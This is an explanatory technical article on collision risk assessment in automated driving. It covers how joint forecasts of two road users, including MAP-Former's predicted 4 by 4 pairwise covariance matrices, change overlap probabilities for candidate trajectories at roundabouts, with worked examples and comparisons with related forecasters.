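# Using predicted pairwise uncertainty to assess the collision risk of candidate trajectories in autonomous driving

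## What a planner needs from a forecast of two road users

Collision risk assessment in automated driving means estimating how likely a vehicle is to hit something, and how much harm would result, if it follows a given path at given times. The software must estimate this for many possible motions before the vehicle moves, without knowing what other road users intend to do. Most methods forecast each surrounding car, cyclist or pedestrian separately. A smaller number forecast road users in pairs and also estimate how the errors in the two forecasts are correlated. Including this correlation can change a computed collision probability by orders of magnitude, but using it to decide whether to brake or drive on takes several more steps, each with its own assumptions.

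An automated car is approaching a small roundabout. Engineers call it the ego vehicle because it is the only car whose motion the software plans. A second car is a few lengths ahead, heading for the same entry. A third is about to enter from the next arm, and its driver may pull in front of the ego vehicle or wait for it to pass. All three are road users, or "agents" in the technical literature.

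### From sensors to a chosen trajectory

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2026) describes the usual software as a chain of sensing, perception, planning, control and actuation. Perception combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data with an estimate of the vehicle's own state to produce a model of the surroundings, such as the locations of cars and free road. Planning produces a path with timing, which control and actuation turn into steering and braking.

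Forecasting sits between perception and planning. Ullrich and colleagues count it as part of planning, while Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, treat it as a separate module. Wang and colleagues also point out that errors pass from one stage to the next. If perception misplaces the entering car by half a metre, the forecast starts half a metre off, and the planner receives that error mixed with the forecaster's own.

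The forecaster's own error is usually the larger one. An automated vehicle has no access to other people's goals or planned manoeuvres and must infer them from motion, context and traffic rules (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*). *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (2025) attributes the greatest uncertainty to predicting where the other vehicle will be. At the roundabout, the entering car's position in three seconds depends on a decision its driver may not have made yet.

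Planning and forecasting both produce future trajectories, but in *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning*, Steiner, Wagner and colleagues (2025) name two differences. A planner is given its vehicle's goal, and it must choose one trajectory that the vehicle can drive. Many planners choose by generating and scoring candidate trajectories, each a possible path with timing.

*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple and strong planner of this kind, the Predictive Driver Model. It combines five target speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit, with three sideways offsets from the lane centre (one metre left, none, one metre right) to produce fifteen candidates. It then simulates how the car would follow each one, using a controller and a simplified model of the car's steering geometry. The planner scores the results on collisions,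 time to collision, progress, comfort and lane rules, and follows the best one. At the roundabout, the ego vehicle's slow candidates would let the third car in, and its fast ones would close the gap to the car ahead.

Distelzweig and colleagues also tested how much the forecasts contribute. In 1,118 mostly routine scenes with recorded traffic, this planner scored 92.84 out of 100 when it assumed that everyone else would keep a constant velocity, 41.07 without any forecast, and 93.80 with the true future. Four planners with more elaborate links between forecasting and planning gained at most 1.4 points from perfect forecasts in those scenes, and one of them lost almost eleven. On a harder set of 80 scenes, all four did worse with perfect forecasts than with their own. None of the forecasts in these tests included covariances between road users, so the experiment does not show whether covariances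 would help. It does show that better forecasts do not always improve a planner's driving.

Planners that reason about uncertainty replace the yes-or-no collision check with a probability. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, a review of 138 works by Shen, Ou and colleagues (2026), describes a group of planners that build a tree of possible motions, estimate the collision risk at each node from predicted obstacle motion, and prune the risky branches. An inaccurate forecast makes the risk estimate unreliable, and a very uncertain one can leave the planner too cautious to make progress.

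### Describing an uncertain position

Let $x$ be distance along the ego vehicle's approach road and $y$ distance across it. A forecast might put the car ahead 20 metres further along the road two seconds from now. That figure is the mean, the average over all the positions the forecast allows at that instant. The variance is the average squared deviation from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the spread in metres. For a car on a straight lane, the standard deviation might be 2 metres in $x$ and a fraction of a metre in $y$, because its braking is much harder to predict than its lane position.

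Once the car is on the bend of the roundabout, the two errors become related, because a car that gets further along than expected is also further round the curve. Covariance measures this relationship as the average product of the two errors. It is positive when both errors tend to fall on the same side of their means and negative when they tend to fall on opposite sides. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, a unitless number between −1 and 1.

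The Gaussian density, the bell curve extended to several dimensions, needs nothing beyond means, variances and covariances. For $k$ coordinates collected in a vector $\mathbf z$, with mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

$$p(\mathbf z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^k\det\Sigma}}\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(\mathbf z-\boldsymbol\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf z-\boldsymbol\mu)\Big).$$

For one car in the plane, $k=2$ and the lines of equal density are ellipses, longest in the direction where the forecast is least certain. Integrating the density over a region gives the probability that the car is inside that region.

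A single ellipse works for the car ahead but not for the car about to enter. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same past can lead to several different futures. The entering driver goes first or waits, and a single Gaussian stretched over both outcomes would have its mean between the give-way line and the middle of the ring, where the car will hardly ever be at that instant. Forecasters therefore use modes, which are distinct futures that each have their own Gaussian and weight, with the weights adding up to one. A forecast might give "goes first" a weight of 0.3 and "waits" 0.7. The weighted sum of the two densities is a Gaussian mixture.

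### Marginal and joint forecasts

A marginal forecast is a probability distribution over the future of one road user, and a joint forecast is a single distribution over the futures of several. For $n$ road users with futures $s_1,\dots,s_n$, Shi and colleagues write the marginal version as the product $p(s_1)\,p(s_2)\cdots p(s_n)$ and the joint version as $p(s_1,s_2,\dots,s_n)$. The product assumes that the futures are independent once the past is known. A marginal forecaster may still use everyone's past, including the fact that the ego vehicle has been closely following the road user ahead. But it leaves out the link between what the two will do next because, according to *Driving is a Game* (2025), it averages over the possible behaviours of everybody else.

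How two road users' behavior is related can determine whether a situation is dangerous. Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car toward a roundabout, and an outside observer gives each vehicle a probability of one half of braking before it. An attentive follower brakes exactly when the leader does, while an inattentive follower brakes just as often but independently of the leader.

| Leader | Follower | Probability, attentive follower | Probability, inattentive follower |
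|---|---|---|---|
| brakes | brakes | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| brakes | keeps speed | 0 | 1/4 |
| keeps speed | brakes | 0 | 1/4 |
| keeps speed | keeps speed | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Each car brakes half the time in both cases, so the marginal forecasts are identical. The dangerous outcome is in the second row, where the leader brakes and the follower does not. This never happens with the attentive follower, but it happens one time in four with the other follower. A planner cannot detect this difference from the separate forecasts, however accurate they are.

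The same holds for continuous positions. The gap between the two cars has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_2-x_1)=\operatorname{Var}(x_1)+\operatorname{Var}(x_2)-2\operatorname{Cov}(x_1,x_2),$$

so with standard deviations of 2 metres each, a correlation of 0.9 shrinks the standard deviation of the gap from 2.8 metres to 0.9. Positive correlation holds the gap near its mean. That makes for safety if the mean gap is comfortable. But if the forecast puts the ego vehicle and the entering car on the same stretch of the ring at the same moment, errors that move together in this way concentrate probability on contact.

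Planners often multiply two separate Gaussians, which treats the two positions as independent. *Finding the Easy Way Through* (2025), on robots moving among people, uses this product but notes that the positions are dependent, so the true collision probability is typically lower, and that estimating it would require coupling planning with prediction. It is reasonable to expect a lower probability when people are avoiding each other, but this is not guaranteed when a driver has not seen the other car.

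Independent forecasts also mislead planners about whole manoeuvres. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two cars whose forecasts are each plausible but together have the cars crossing an intersection at the same time and colliding. An automated vehicle that plans around such a forecast may brake hard unnecessarily, drive too timidly, or carry out an unsafe plan. Joint training only partly solves this problem. In the paper's tests on a large set of recorded traffic scenes, the best of the jointly trained models lowered the collision rate among the forecast road users from 0.0094, for recombined marginal forecasts, to 0.0085. Another family of joint models predicted positions more accurately but produced more of these collisions, with rates between 0.0114 and 0.0165.

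A joint forecast can represent the dependence between two road users in the choice of mode and in the covariance within each mode. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) uses a single mode index for all road users, so that "the third car goes first and the ego vehicle slows" is one future with one weight. This also avoids the 216 combinations that would result from giving each of three cars six separate modes. Within a mode, however, the scheme gives each road user a separate covariance and leaves their remaining errors unlinked. How much the ego vehicle slows will depend on whether the third car goes first briskly or hesitantly, and capturing this dependence requires a covariance between the two cars within the mode.

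### The pair density and the proposal

Collect the positions of two road users at one future instant in a single vector, $\mathbf z=(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)$, with the ego vehicle as number 1. Their joint density is the pair density. If it is Gaussian within each mode, it has four means and a 4 by 4 covariance matrix, which falls into 2 by 2 blocks:

$$\Sigma=\begin{bmatrix}\Sigma_{11}&\Sigma_{12}\\[2pt] \Sigma_{12}^{\top}&\Sigma_{22}\end{bmatrix},\qquad
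\Sigma_{12}=\begin{bmatrix}\operatorname{Cov}(x_1,x_2)&\operatorname{Cov}(x_1,y_2)\\[2pt] \operatorname{Cov}(y_1,x_2)&\operatorname{Cov}(y_1,y_2)\end{bmatrix}.$$

The diagonal blocks $\Sigma_{11}$ and $\Sigma_{22}$ are the covariances of each road user's marginal forecast. The cross-covariance block $\Sigma_{12}$ is the only information that the marginal forecasts lack. Setting it to zero turns the Gaussian back into a product of two marginals. The matrix has ten distinct entries, three in each diagonal block and four in $\Sigma_{12}$.

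When the ego vehicle and the car ahead are both on the approach road, the correlation between them appears mainly in $\operatorname{Cov}(x_1,x_2)$. If the second road user is instead the entering car, which moves across that road, its hesitation appears in $y_2$. The correlation then shifts to $\operatorname{Cov}(x_1,y_2)$, while $\operatorname{Cov}(y_1,x_2)$ may be close to zero, so the cross-covariance block need not be symmetric. The lower-left block is its transpose.

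Steiner, Klemp and Stiller (2024), in *MAP-FORMER*, proposed predicting such matrices as a foundation for assessing the risk of trajectories. (They call the two off-diagonal blocks identical, but each is the transpose of the other.) Existing forecasters deliver either joint trajectories with a weight for each mode or Gaussian densities for single road users. They argue that neither contains enough information about the dependence between interacting drivers to support a reliable risk assessment. Their neural network, trained on recordings of roundabouts, outputs a matrix for each pair, mode and time step. They also suggest that the ego vehicle could use densities for pairs that don't include it, such as the car ahead and the entering car.

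*Collaborative Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) dropped the independence assumption and modelled the covariance between each pair of road users. In 2024, Steiner, Klemp and Stiller, who believed that they were the first to predict covariances for pairs of agents, proposed using the predicted pair matrices to assess risk. They computed no collision probabilities, ranked no trajectories, and left the risk analysis to a follow-up paper.

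For marginal forecasts, the route from density to collision probability is well trodden. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), one such calculation places a Gaussian around each forecast position, with a preset covariance that grows with time, and integrates the density over the ego vehicle's outline, a rectangle of about 4.1 by 1.85 metres. It then combines the results over road users and time steps as if all were independent. A predicted pair covariance would replace the preset one and leave designers to rework the rest. The steps from matrix to decision are these:

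1. The forecaster outputs, for each mode and future instant, the mean positions of two road users and their 4 by 4 covariance matrix.
2. The planner puts a candidate trajectory in place of the forecast for the ego vehicle and adjusts the other road user's forecast accordingly.
3. It integrates the resulting density over all positions at which the two outlines intersect, which gives the overlap probability at that instant.
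4. It combines modes, instants and road users into the trajectory collision probability, the probability of at least one collision along the way.
5. It ranks or rejects candidates by that probability, or by risk, meaning collision probability weighted by severity.

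## How a network predicts the shared uncertainty of two road users

A single recording of a traffic scene can't provide the correct covariance matrix. It shows only one outcome, in which the entering car either went first or waited, and a correlation only appears over many repetitions. A network therefore has to learn from thousands of similar scenes how far two road users tend to deviate from their forecasts and how often they deviate together. MAP-Former, which Steiner and colleagues built for this, predicts its matrices in one pass from one second of observed motion.

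### From observed tracks to pairs

The training data come from rounD, which contains six hours of drone recordings of 13,746 road users at German roundabouts. The network uses five positions per second. It first turns each past position into an embedding, a long list of numbers that later layers can compare and combine. A Transformer encoder, the kind of network that language models use, then updates each embedding with a weighted mix of the others in the same track, an operation called self-attention. At this stage, the network does not combine information from different road users.

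A second encoder adds information about the surroundings. It takes a graph whose nodes are the road users and points of the road map. Every road user is linked to every other and to all map points within 5 metres. Steiner and colleagues tried two versions of this encoder. In one, a graph neural network repeatedly sums the embeddings of each node's neighbours and transforms the result. In the other, a second Transformer compares the nodes directly. After this step, the embedding of the entering car can depend on how fast the ego vehicle is approaching.

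The decoder starts with one learned embedding for each road user and future instant. It relates the instants to each other, then uses the encoded surroundings and finally the encoded past. Six small output networks, called heads, turn the result into six future trajectories per road user. These trajectories form six joint modes, so the third trajectory of one road user belongs to the same predicted future as the third trajectory of every other. The trajectories supply the means of the pair densities.

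For the covariances, the network picks one road user as the ego vehicle and joins its embedding end to end with that of each other road user. Another six heads, one per mode, convert each joined embedding into ten numbers. A scene with 25 road users thus gives 24 pairs, each containing the ego vehicle. The same architecture could pair every road user with every other, but Steiner and colleagues mention this only as a possible extension. The network's input does not include any road user's future motion, not even the ego vehicle's own plan, so the predicted matrix includes uncertainty about the ego vehicle's behaviour, just as it does for the other road user.

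### Ten numbers that always make a valid matrix

The covariance matrix must be positive definite, meaning that every weighted sum of the coordinates has a positive variance. If a network output the matrix's ten distinct entries directly, the result might not meet this condition. For example, the network could give two positions a variance of 1 each and a covariance of 2. The gap between them would then have a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 2 = −2, which is impossible.

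MAP-Former avoids the problem by predicting the factors of the matrix:

$$\Sigma=LDL^{\top},\quad
L=\begin{bmatrix}1&&&\\a&1&&\\b&c&1&\\d&e&f&1\end{bmatrix},\quad
D=\operatorname{diag}(\hat\sigma_{x_1}^2,\hat\sigma_{y_1}^2,\hat\sigma_{x_2}^2,\hat\sigma_{y_2}^2).$$

The blank entries of $L$ are zero. The factors express the two cars' errors as weighted sums of four independent random errors $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_4$, whose variances are the entries of $D$. The first car's error is $\varepsilon_1$ in $x$ and $a\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ in $y$. The second car's error in $x$ is $b\varepsilon_1+c\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_3$, and the last row of $L$ gives its error in $y$ in the same way. Any real values of $a$ to $f$ give a valid covariance matrix, provided that the four variances in $D$ are positive. The network ensures this by applying the softplus function, which turns any number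 into a positive one, and adding a small constant as a floor. The entries $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$ link the two cars, and the cross-covariance block is zero exactly when all four are zero.

As an example, let the ego vehicle follow another car along the approach road, with $b=0.9$, the other five entries of $L$ at zero, and variances of 4, 0.25, 0.76 and 0.25 square metres in $D$. Multiplying out gives

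$$\Sigma=\begin{bmatrix}4&0&3.6&0\\0&0.25&0&0\\3.6&0&4&0\\0&0&0&0.25\end{bmatrix}.$$

The second car's variance along the road is $0.9^2\times4+0.76=4$, so both cars have a standard deviation of 2 metres in that direction. Their covariance is $0.9\times4=3.6$ and their correlation is 0.9. The 0.76 is the second car's entry in $D$, which holds only the part of that car's error variance that the first car's error does not explain.

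### Training on what happened

During training, the network compares each predicted density with the positions the two road users really reached. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the density at those positions:

$$\ell=\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma+\tfrac12(\mathbf z-\boldsymbol\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf z-\boldsymbol\mu)+2\log(2\pi).$$

The first term penalises wide densities, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted spread. With the factorisation, $\det\Sigma$ is the product of the four entries of $D$, which is 0.19 here.

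If both cars end up 2 metres further along than forecast, the loss for the matrix above is −0.30, leaving out the constant, compared with 1.00 for a matrix with the same variances and no cross-covariance. If one car is 2 metres ahead of its forecast and the other 2 metres behind, the loss is 9.17 with cross-covariance and still 1.00 without it. For errors of this size, predicting a correlation of 0.9 lowers the average loss only if the two errors point the same way in at least 86 per cent of similar cases. The loss therefore encourages the network to predict a strong correlation only where the data support one.

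Each future instant has its own matrix and its own loss term, so the output does not include the covariance between errors at different times, such as two and three seconds ahead.

### The test on roundabouts

Steiner and colleagues compared three versions of the network on rounD. They took the joint mode closest to the recorded outcome and averaged its position errors over all road users and all instants up to 3 or 5 seconds. A scene counted as a miss if any road user's final position in the closest mode was more than 2 metres off.

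| Version | Average error, 3 s / 5 s | Final error, 3 s / 5 s | Scene miss rate, 3 s / 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tracks only | 0.71 / 1.49 m | 1.84 / 4.03 m | 0.90 / 0.97 |
| With graph neural network | 0.60 / 1.30 m | 1.59 / 3.48 m | 0.83 / 0.96 |
| With second Transformer | 0.52 / 1.20 m | 1.38 / 3.22 m | 0.75 / 0.95 |

The average errors of 0.52 and 1.20 metres understate the error a planner would face, because they use the closest of the six modes, which a planner cannot identify in advance. The miss rates overstate how often individual predictions fail, because one bad prediction makes the whole scene a miss. If ten road users each had an independent 90 per cent chance of finishing within 2 metres of their prediction, 65 per cent of scenes would still count as misses. The second encoder clearly helped, but it adds the map and the other road users at the same time, so the table does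 not show how much of the gain came from interaction.

None of these figures depends on the covariances. Steiner and colleagues did not report the natural comparison, a version with every cross-covariance set to zero. Their evidence on the matrices is a picture of one scene with twelve road users. For each pair that included the chosen vehicle, they added up the absolute values of the four cross-covariances and drew a line between the two, with thicker lines for larger sums. The thickest line led to the vehicle in front, and the next thickest led to a nearby road user and a person tending the planted area in the middle. One of the thinnest led to a distant car with others in between.

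The sum is a poor measure of dependence, even though that ordering is plausible. Uncertain forecasts inflate it, because a covariance grows with both standard deviations. Two positions with standard deviations of 4 metres and a correlation of 0.2 have a covariance of 3.2 square metres, while two with standard deviations of 1 metre and a correlation of 0.9 have a covariance of only 0.9 square metres. The person in the planted area may have a thick line only because their path is hard to predict. The sum also depends on the direction of the map's axes. If the only cross-covariance is between $x_1$ and $x_2$, turning the axes by 45 degrees spreads it over all four entries and doubles the sum, though nothing on the road has changed. Taking absolute values also removes the sign, which determines whether the gap between two cars is more or less certain than separate forecasts suggest.

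Mutual information would avoid the first two problems. For a Gaussian pair it is

$$I=\tfrac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma_{11}\,\det\Sigma_{22}}{\det\Sigma},$$

which is zero only when the cross-covariance is zero and does not change with units or axes. For the two cars on the approach road it is 0.83.

No preprint of the promised follow-up paper on risk seems to exist, though it may have come out elsewhere.

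### Earlier networks with covariances between road users

Three years before MAP-Former, *Collaborative Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Trajectory Forecasting* introduced a network that predicts how road users' errors vary together. It replaces the usual diagonal covariance matrix with a full one covering all road users in a scene. This matrix has one row and one column per road user, so each pair shares a single number, whereas MAP-Former uses a block of four. The matrix therefore cannot represent a correlation between one car's error in $x$ and another's error in $y$. The network predicts the inverse of the matrix, also as $LDL^{\top}$, which makes the loss easy to compute and the matrix valid for the whole scene.

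The same work also tests the method on synthetic data, in which three road users move in straight lines with added noise. The experimenters chose the covariance of the noise, so they could compare predictions with the true matrix, which is not possible in real traffic. The average error in the covariance fell from 1.98 when the network predicted separate variances to 1.01 when it predicted the full matrix, and the divergence between the true and predicted Gaussians fell from 6.68 to 0.40. This shows that a network can recover covariances from outcomes alone when the noise is Gaussian and the motion is very simple.

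On recorded traffic, the experimenters could check only whether the mean forecasts improved, which they did slightly. The Gaussian version reduced the final error of LaneGCN, an established forecaster, from 3.19 to 3.14 metres on the Argoverse driving dataset. The largest gain, from 9.79 to 9.22 metres, was for another forecaster, VectorNet, on the nuScenes dataset with a heavier-tailed Laplace density. Most gains shrank when the experimenters removed the part of the network that exchanges information between road users.

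That first version predicted a single future. Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Uncertainty Benefits Multi-Agent Multi-Modal Trajectory Forecasting*, extended it to several modes, each with its own matrix at every instant. They also redesigned the estimator so that listing the road users in a different order only reorders the matrix. MAP-Former does not guarantee this, because it joins two embeddings in a fixed order, and swapping them could produce a different density for the same two cars.

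*IPCC-TP* (Zhu, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a pair density. For each pair of road users, it predicts one correlation between the distances they will travel from their present positions. A value near 1 means that two cars behave alike, as when one follows the other. A value near −1 suggests that one gives way if the other keeps going. The method then uses the cars' headings to convert each pair's correlation into a 2 by 2 block, and assembles the blocks into one matrix for the scene.

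Predicting one correlation instead of four saves memory but makes the matrix more likely to be invalid. Unless a car is driving exactly along a map axis, the conversion puts the same correlation, apart from its sign, in all four positions. If each car's own errors in $x$ and $y$ are uncorrelated, any value above 0.5 in magnitude then makes the matrix invalid. This may partly explain why training failed at the first step until Zhu and colleagues added 0.0001 to every variance. Adding a tenth of that amount only delayed the failure, and adding ten times as much produced worse forecasts than the original network.

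With the right constant, the final error of a forecaster called AutoBots fell from 5.76 to 4.79 metres on a sample of scenes from Argoverse 2. When Zhu and colleagues applied the 2021 method to the same forecaster, the error was 4.85 metres. The two ways of writing the covariance performed almost equally well, so most of the gain came from including a covariance.

Steiner and colleagues cite none of these three works, and their claim to be the first does not hold in general. Zhu and colleagues describe their output as pairwise joint Gaussians. MAP-Former does add an unrestricted 4 by 4 matrix for each pair and mode, with four free cross-covariances, and Steiner and colleagues propose using it to assess risk.

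### Dependence without cross-covariances

A forecaster can also link whole trajectories. Luo, Park and colleagues (2022), in *JFP*, start from a marginal forecaster that gives each road user six candidate futures with probabilities $q$. A small network then examines each pair of road users and fills a 6 by 6 table with a penalty $E$ for every combination of their futures. The joint probability is

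$$p(s_1,\dots,s_n)\;\propto\;\prod_i q(s_i)\prod_{(i,j)}e^{-E_{ij}(s_i,s_j)}.$$

If the entering car at the roundabout goes first with probability 0.3 and the ego vehicle keeps its speed with probability 0.7, multiplying the two gives a probability of 0.21 that both happen. If the table multiplies that combination by 0.05 and leaves the other three unchanged, its probability drops to 0.013 after rescaling. The probability that the entering car goes first also drops, from 0.3 to 0.13. Such a penalty therefore changes the separate forecasts as well as the link between them, whereas a cross-covariance leaves each car's own density unchanged.

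With 25 road users there are $6^{25}$ combinations, about 28 billion billion, which is far too many to list. Luo and colleagues use message passing, an algorithm that approximates the result by sending summaries along the links between road users, and three rounds were enough. In scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset with two interacting road users, the overlap rate of their most likely futures fell from 0.064 to 0.030. In scenes with up to 40 road users, the average number of overlapping pairs fell from 0.99 to 0.79 when the network linked only those whose most likely paths came close, and to 0.92 when it linked all road users.

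A forecast with fewer overlaps can be less accurate. When Luo and colleagues replaced the learned penalties in the trained network with a rule that forbade every overlap, the overlap count fell further, to 0.75, but the final error for pairs rose from 0.96 to 1.23 metres. A forecaster that rules collisions out would also be of little use to a planner that has to estimate how likely a collision is.

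The simplest way to carry dependence is through joint modes in which each road user has its own independent error. Teoh (2026), in *Coherent Multi-Agent Trajectory Forecasting in Team Sports with CausalTraj*, points out that the shared mode weights already couple the road users, even if every cross-covariance within a mode is zero. For mode weights $w_k$ and mode means $\mu_{1k}$ and $\mu_{2k}$, the overall covariance is

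$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_1,x_2)=\sum_k w_k(\mu_{1k}-\bar\mu_1)(\mu_{2k}-\bar\mu_2)+\sum_k w_k\operatorname{Cov}_k(x_1,x_2).$$

The first sum comes from differences between the modes, and the second is zero when the two vehicles' errors are independent within each mode. Suppose the mode in which the entering car goes first has weight 0.3, and that in this mode the entering car is 8 metres further along its path and the ego vehicle 8 metres further back than in the other mode. The first sum is then $0.3\times0.7\times8\times(-8)$, or about −13 square metres, even with no cross-covariance within either mode.

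Joint modes handle a choice such as "go or wait" well, but a single cross-covariance describes two errors that vary together smoothly more efficiently. The gap between the two cars on the approach road has a standard deviation of 0.9 metres, although each car's position has a standard deviation of 2 metres. With independent errors within each mode, the modes can reproduce the gap's small spread only if each has a standard deviation of about 0.6 metres per car. Covering the whole range of positions for one pair and one manoeuvre would then take about six modes, which is all that MAP-Former has.

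### Joint predictors since 2025

Recent forecasters mostly use joint modes or step-by-step prediction. *JAM* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) first generates 64 separate futures for each of two interacting road users, then combines them into six joint futures. Within a mode, each road user has a mean and a spread in $x$ and $y$, with no covariance of any kind. On the Waymo test for interacting pairs, its average error was 0.87 metres and its final error 1.91 metres, against 0.88 and 1.99 for the network of Luo and colleagues three years earlier. But its miss rate was higher, at 0.45 against 0.42, and its average precision was lower, at 0.15 against 0.21. Average precision depends on how well the mode weights pick out the right future, and a collision probability depends directly on those weights.

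In sports, where many of the newest methods appear, Teoh's network predicts the movement of all players one step at a time. The errors of different players are independent within each mode of a step, but each step starts from the players' new positions, so their futures become linked as they respond to each other. On basketball data, the average error of its best complete scene over four seconds was 1.34 metres, compared with 1.69 for another leading method. The other method was still more accurate when each player's best trajectory could come from a different scene, with an error of 0.71 metres against 0.77. Forecasts that are accurate for individual players can therefore fit together poorly. *Heteroscedastic Diffusion for Multi-Agent Trajectory Modeling* (Capellera, Rubio and colleagues, 2026) predicts a full 2 by 2 covariance for each player at each instant, but again no covariance between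 players.

*JACoP* (2026), a forecaster for pedestrians, is a recent successor to pairwise penalties. It repeatedly redraws one person's trajectory given everyone else's and filters out collisions. In the most crowded of its five test settings, with about 26 people per scene, 0.6 per cent of its predicted trajectories collided with another, compared with 20.5 per cent for an older joint forecaster. But its joint average error was higher, at 0.72 metres against 0.62. As with the rule that Luo and colleagues tried, fewer collisions came with lower accuracy.

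These methods also differ in how much information they give the network about which road users affect which others. *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (Mészáros, Alonso-Mora and Kober, 2025) compares several approaches within a single network on four driving datasets, including rounD. The network predicts road users in sequence, each given the futures of those that influence it. One version learns these links purely from data. Others define them by distance and viewing angle, or by which of two road users reaches a crossing point first. A further rule covers paths that would have crossed if neither road user had reacted, because a pedestrian waiting at the kerb interacts with traffic without crossing its path.

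Letting the network find the links itself worsened performance more often than not, while well-defined links, such as who passes first, often clearly improved it. This fits what Luo and colleagues found when they linked every road user to every other. MAP-Former's second encoder also links all road users to each other, so information about who passes first might improve its matrices too, but nobody has tested this.

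### Making the pairs fit together

MAP-Former predicts each pair's matrix separately, so a road user's variances can differ from one pair to another. Its means are the same in every pair because it has only one set of trajectories. For example, at the same instant and in the same mode, the ego vehicle might have a standard deviation of 2 metres in its pair with the car ahead and 3 metres in its pair with the entering car, which would give the planner two different forecasts of the ego vehicle.

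Even if every car had the same variance in all its pairs, the correlations could contradict each other. Take three cars in a line with variances of 1. One matrix gives cars 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.9, another gives cars 2 and 3 a correlation of 0.9, and a third gives cars 1 and 3 a correlation of zero. Each is valid by itself. Together they imply that

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_1-x_2+x_3)=3-2(0.9)-2(0.9)+2(0)=-0.6,$$

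so no joint density for the three cars can have these correlations. If cars 1 and 3 both move closely with car 2, they must also move with each other, and their correlation has to be at least 0.62.

This second problem can arise only if the network also predicts pairs that don't include the ego vehicle, such as the car ahead and the entering car. If every pair includes the ego vehicle and the pairs agree on its variance, a valid density for the whole scene always exists. One example is the density in which the other road users are independent given the ego vehicle's position.

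Predicting all pairs also makes the output much larger. In rounD, a frame contains up to 25 road users, who form $25\times24/2=300$ pairs. A 5-second forecast at five positions per second has 25 instants, so with six modes the network predicts $300\times25\times6=45{,}000$ matrices, or 450,000 numbers. The 24 pairs that include the ego vehicle need only 3,600 matrices.

A single matrix for the whole scene would be smaller than the separate pairwise matrices combined. For 25 road users, it has 50 rows and 50 columns, with 1,275 distinct entries per mode and instant, against 3,000 for the 300 separate pairs. The pairs need more entries because they include each road user's own covariance 24 times, and the variances are inconsistent when these copies differ. A network could predict the large matrix in the form $LDL^{\top}$, as the 2021 work did for its simpler version, and read off any pair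 it needs, which would make all the pairs consistent. The drawback is that every road user's numbers would depend on a factorisation of the whole scene's matrix, which changes size whenever someone enters or leaves the roundabout.

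## The probability that two vehicles overlap at one instant

Whether two cars overlap depends only on their outlines, their headings and the position of one relative to the other. A planner can therefore reduce a pair density from four coordinates to the two coordinates of relative position before it computes any probability. The cross-covariance matters at this step.

### From two positions to one

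Let $\mathbf p_1$ and $\mathbf p_2$ be the centres of the two cars and $\mathbf r=\mathbf p_2-\mathbf p_1$ their relative position. The error in $\mathbf r$ is the second car's error minus the first car's. Multiplying that difference by its own transpose and averaging gives four terms, one for each block of the pair's covariance matrix:

$$\boldsymbol\mu_r=\boldsymbol\mu_2-\boldsymbol\mu_1,\qquad \Sigma_r=\Sigma_{11}+\Sigma_{22}-\Sigma_{12}-\Sigma_{21}.$$

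Here $\Sigma_{21}$ is the transpose of $\Sigma_{12}$. If the pair density is Gaussian, the density of $\mathbf r$ is Gaussian too.

The usual formula for the covariance of the relative position is $\Sigma_{11}+\Sigma_{22}$, which is correct only if the cross-covariance is zero. *A Closed-Loop Linear Covariance Framework for Vehicle Path Planning* (2021) states this assumption explicitly. It takes the difference of two independent positions on a line and integrates the density of that difference over all separations below a threshold. Other papers make the assumption implicitly. In *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023) first write the overlap probability as an integral over the joint density of a robot and an obstacle, which allows any dependence between them, but for Gaussians they add the two covariances. In *Interpretable Collision Avoidance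 and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, Xu, Park and colleagues (2026) likewise add the covariances of the ego vehicle's position error and the other car's forecast error.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the missing terms can matter. Two cars, each 5 metres long, drive in the same lane. Their centres are 10 metres apart on average, and each position has a standard deviation of 2 metres. The cars overlap if their centres come within 5 metres of each other.

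| Correlation | Variance of the gap | Standard deviation of the gap | Overlap probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 14.4 m² | 3.8 m | 9.4% |
| 0 | 8.0 m² | 2.8 m | 3.9% |
| +0.8 | 1.6 m² | 1.3 m | 0.004% |

The marginal forecasts are identical in all three rows. Without correlation, the vehicles overlap only if the gap differs from its mean by at least 1.8 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.8 raises this threshold to 4.0 standard deviations, which makes an overlap about a thousand times less likely. The negative correlation makes an overlap only 2.4 times as likely as it is without correlation.

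Positive correlation raises the overlap probability when the cars already overlap at their predicted mean positions. With a mean distance of 4 metres between their centres, the probability is 64 per cent without correlation and 79 per cent with a correlation of 0.8.

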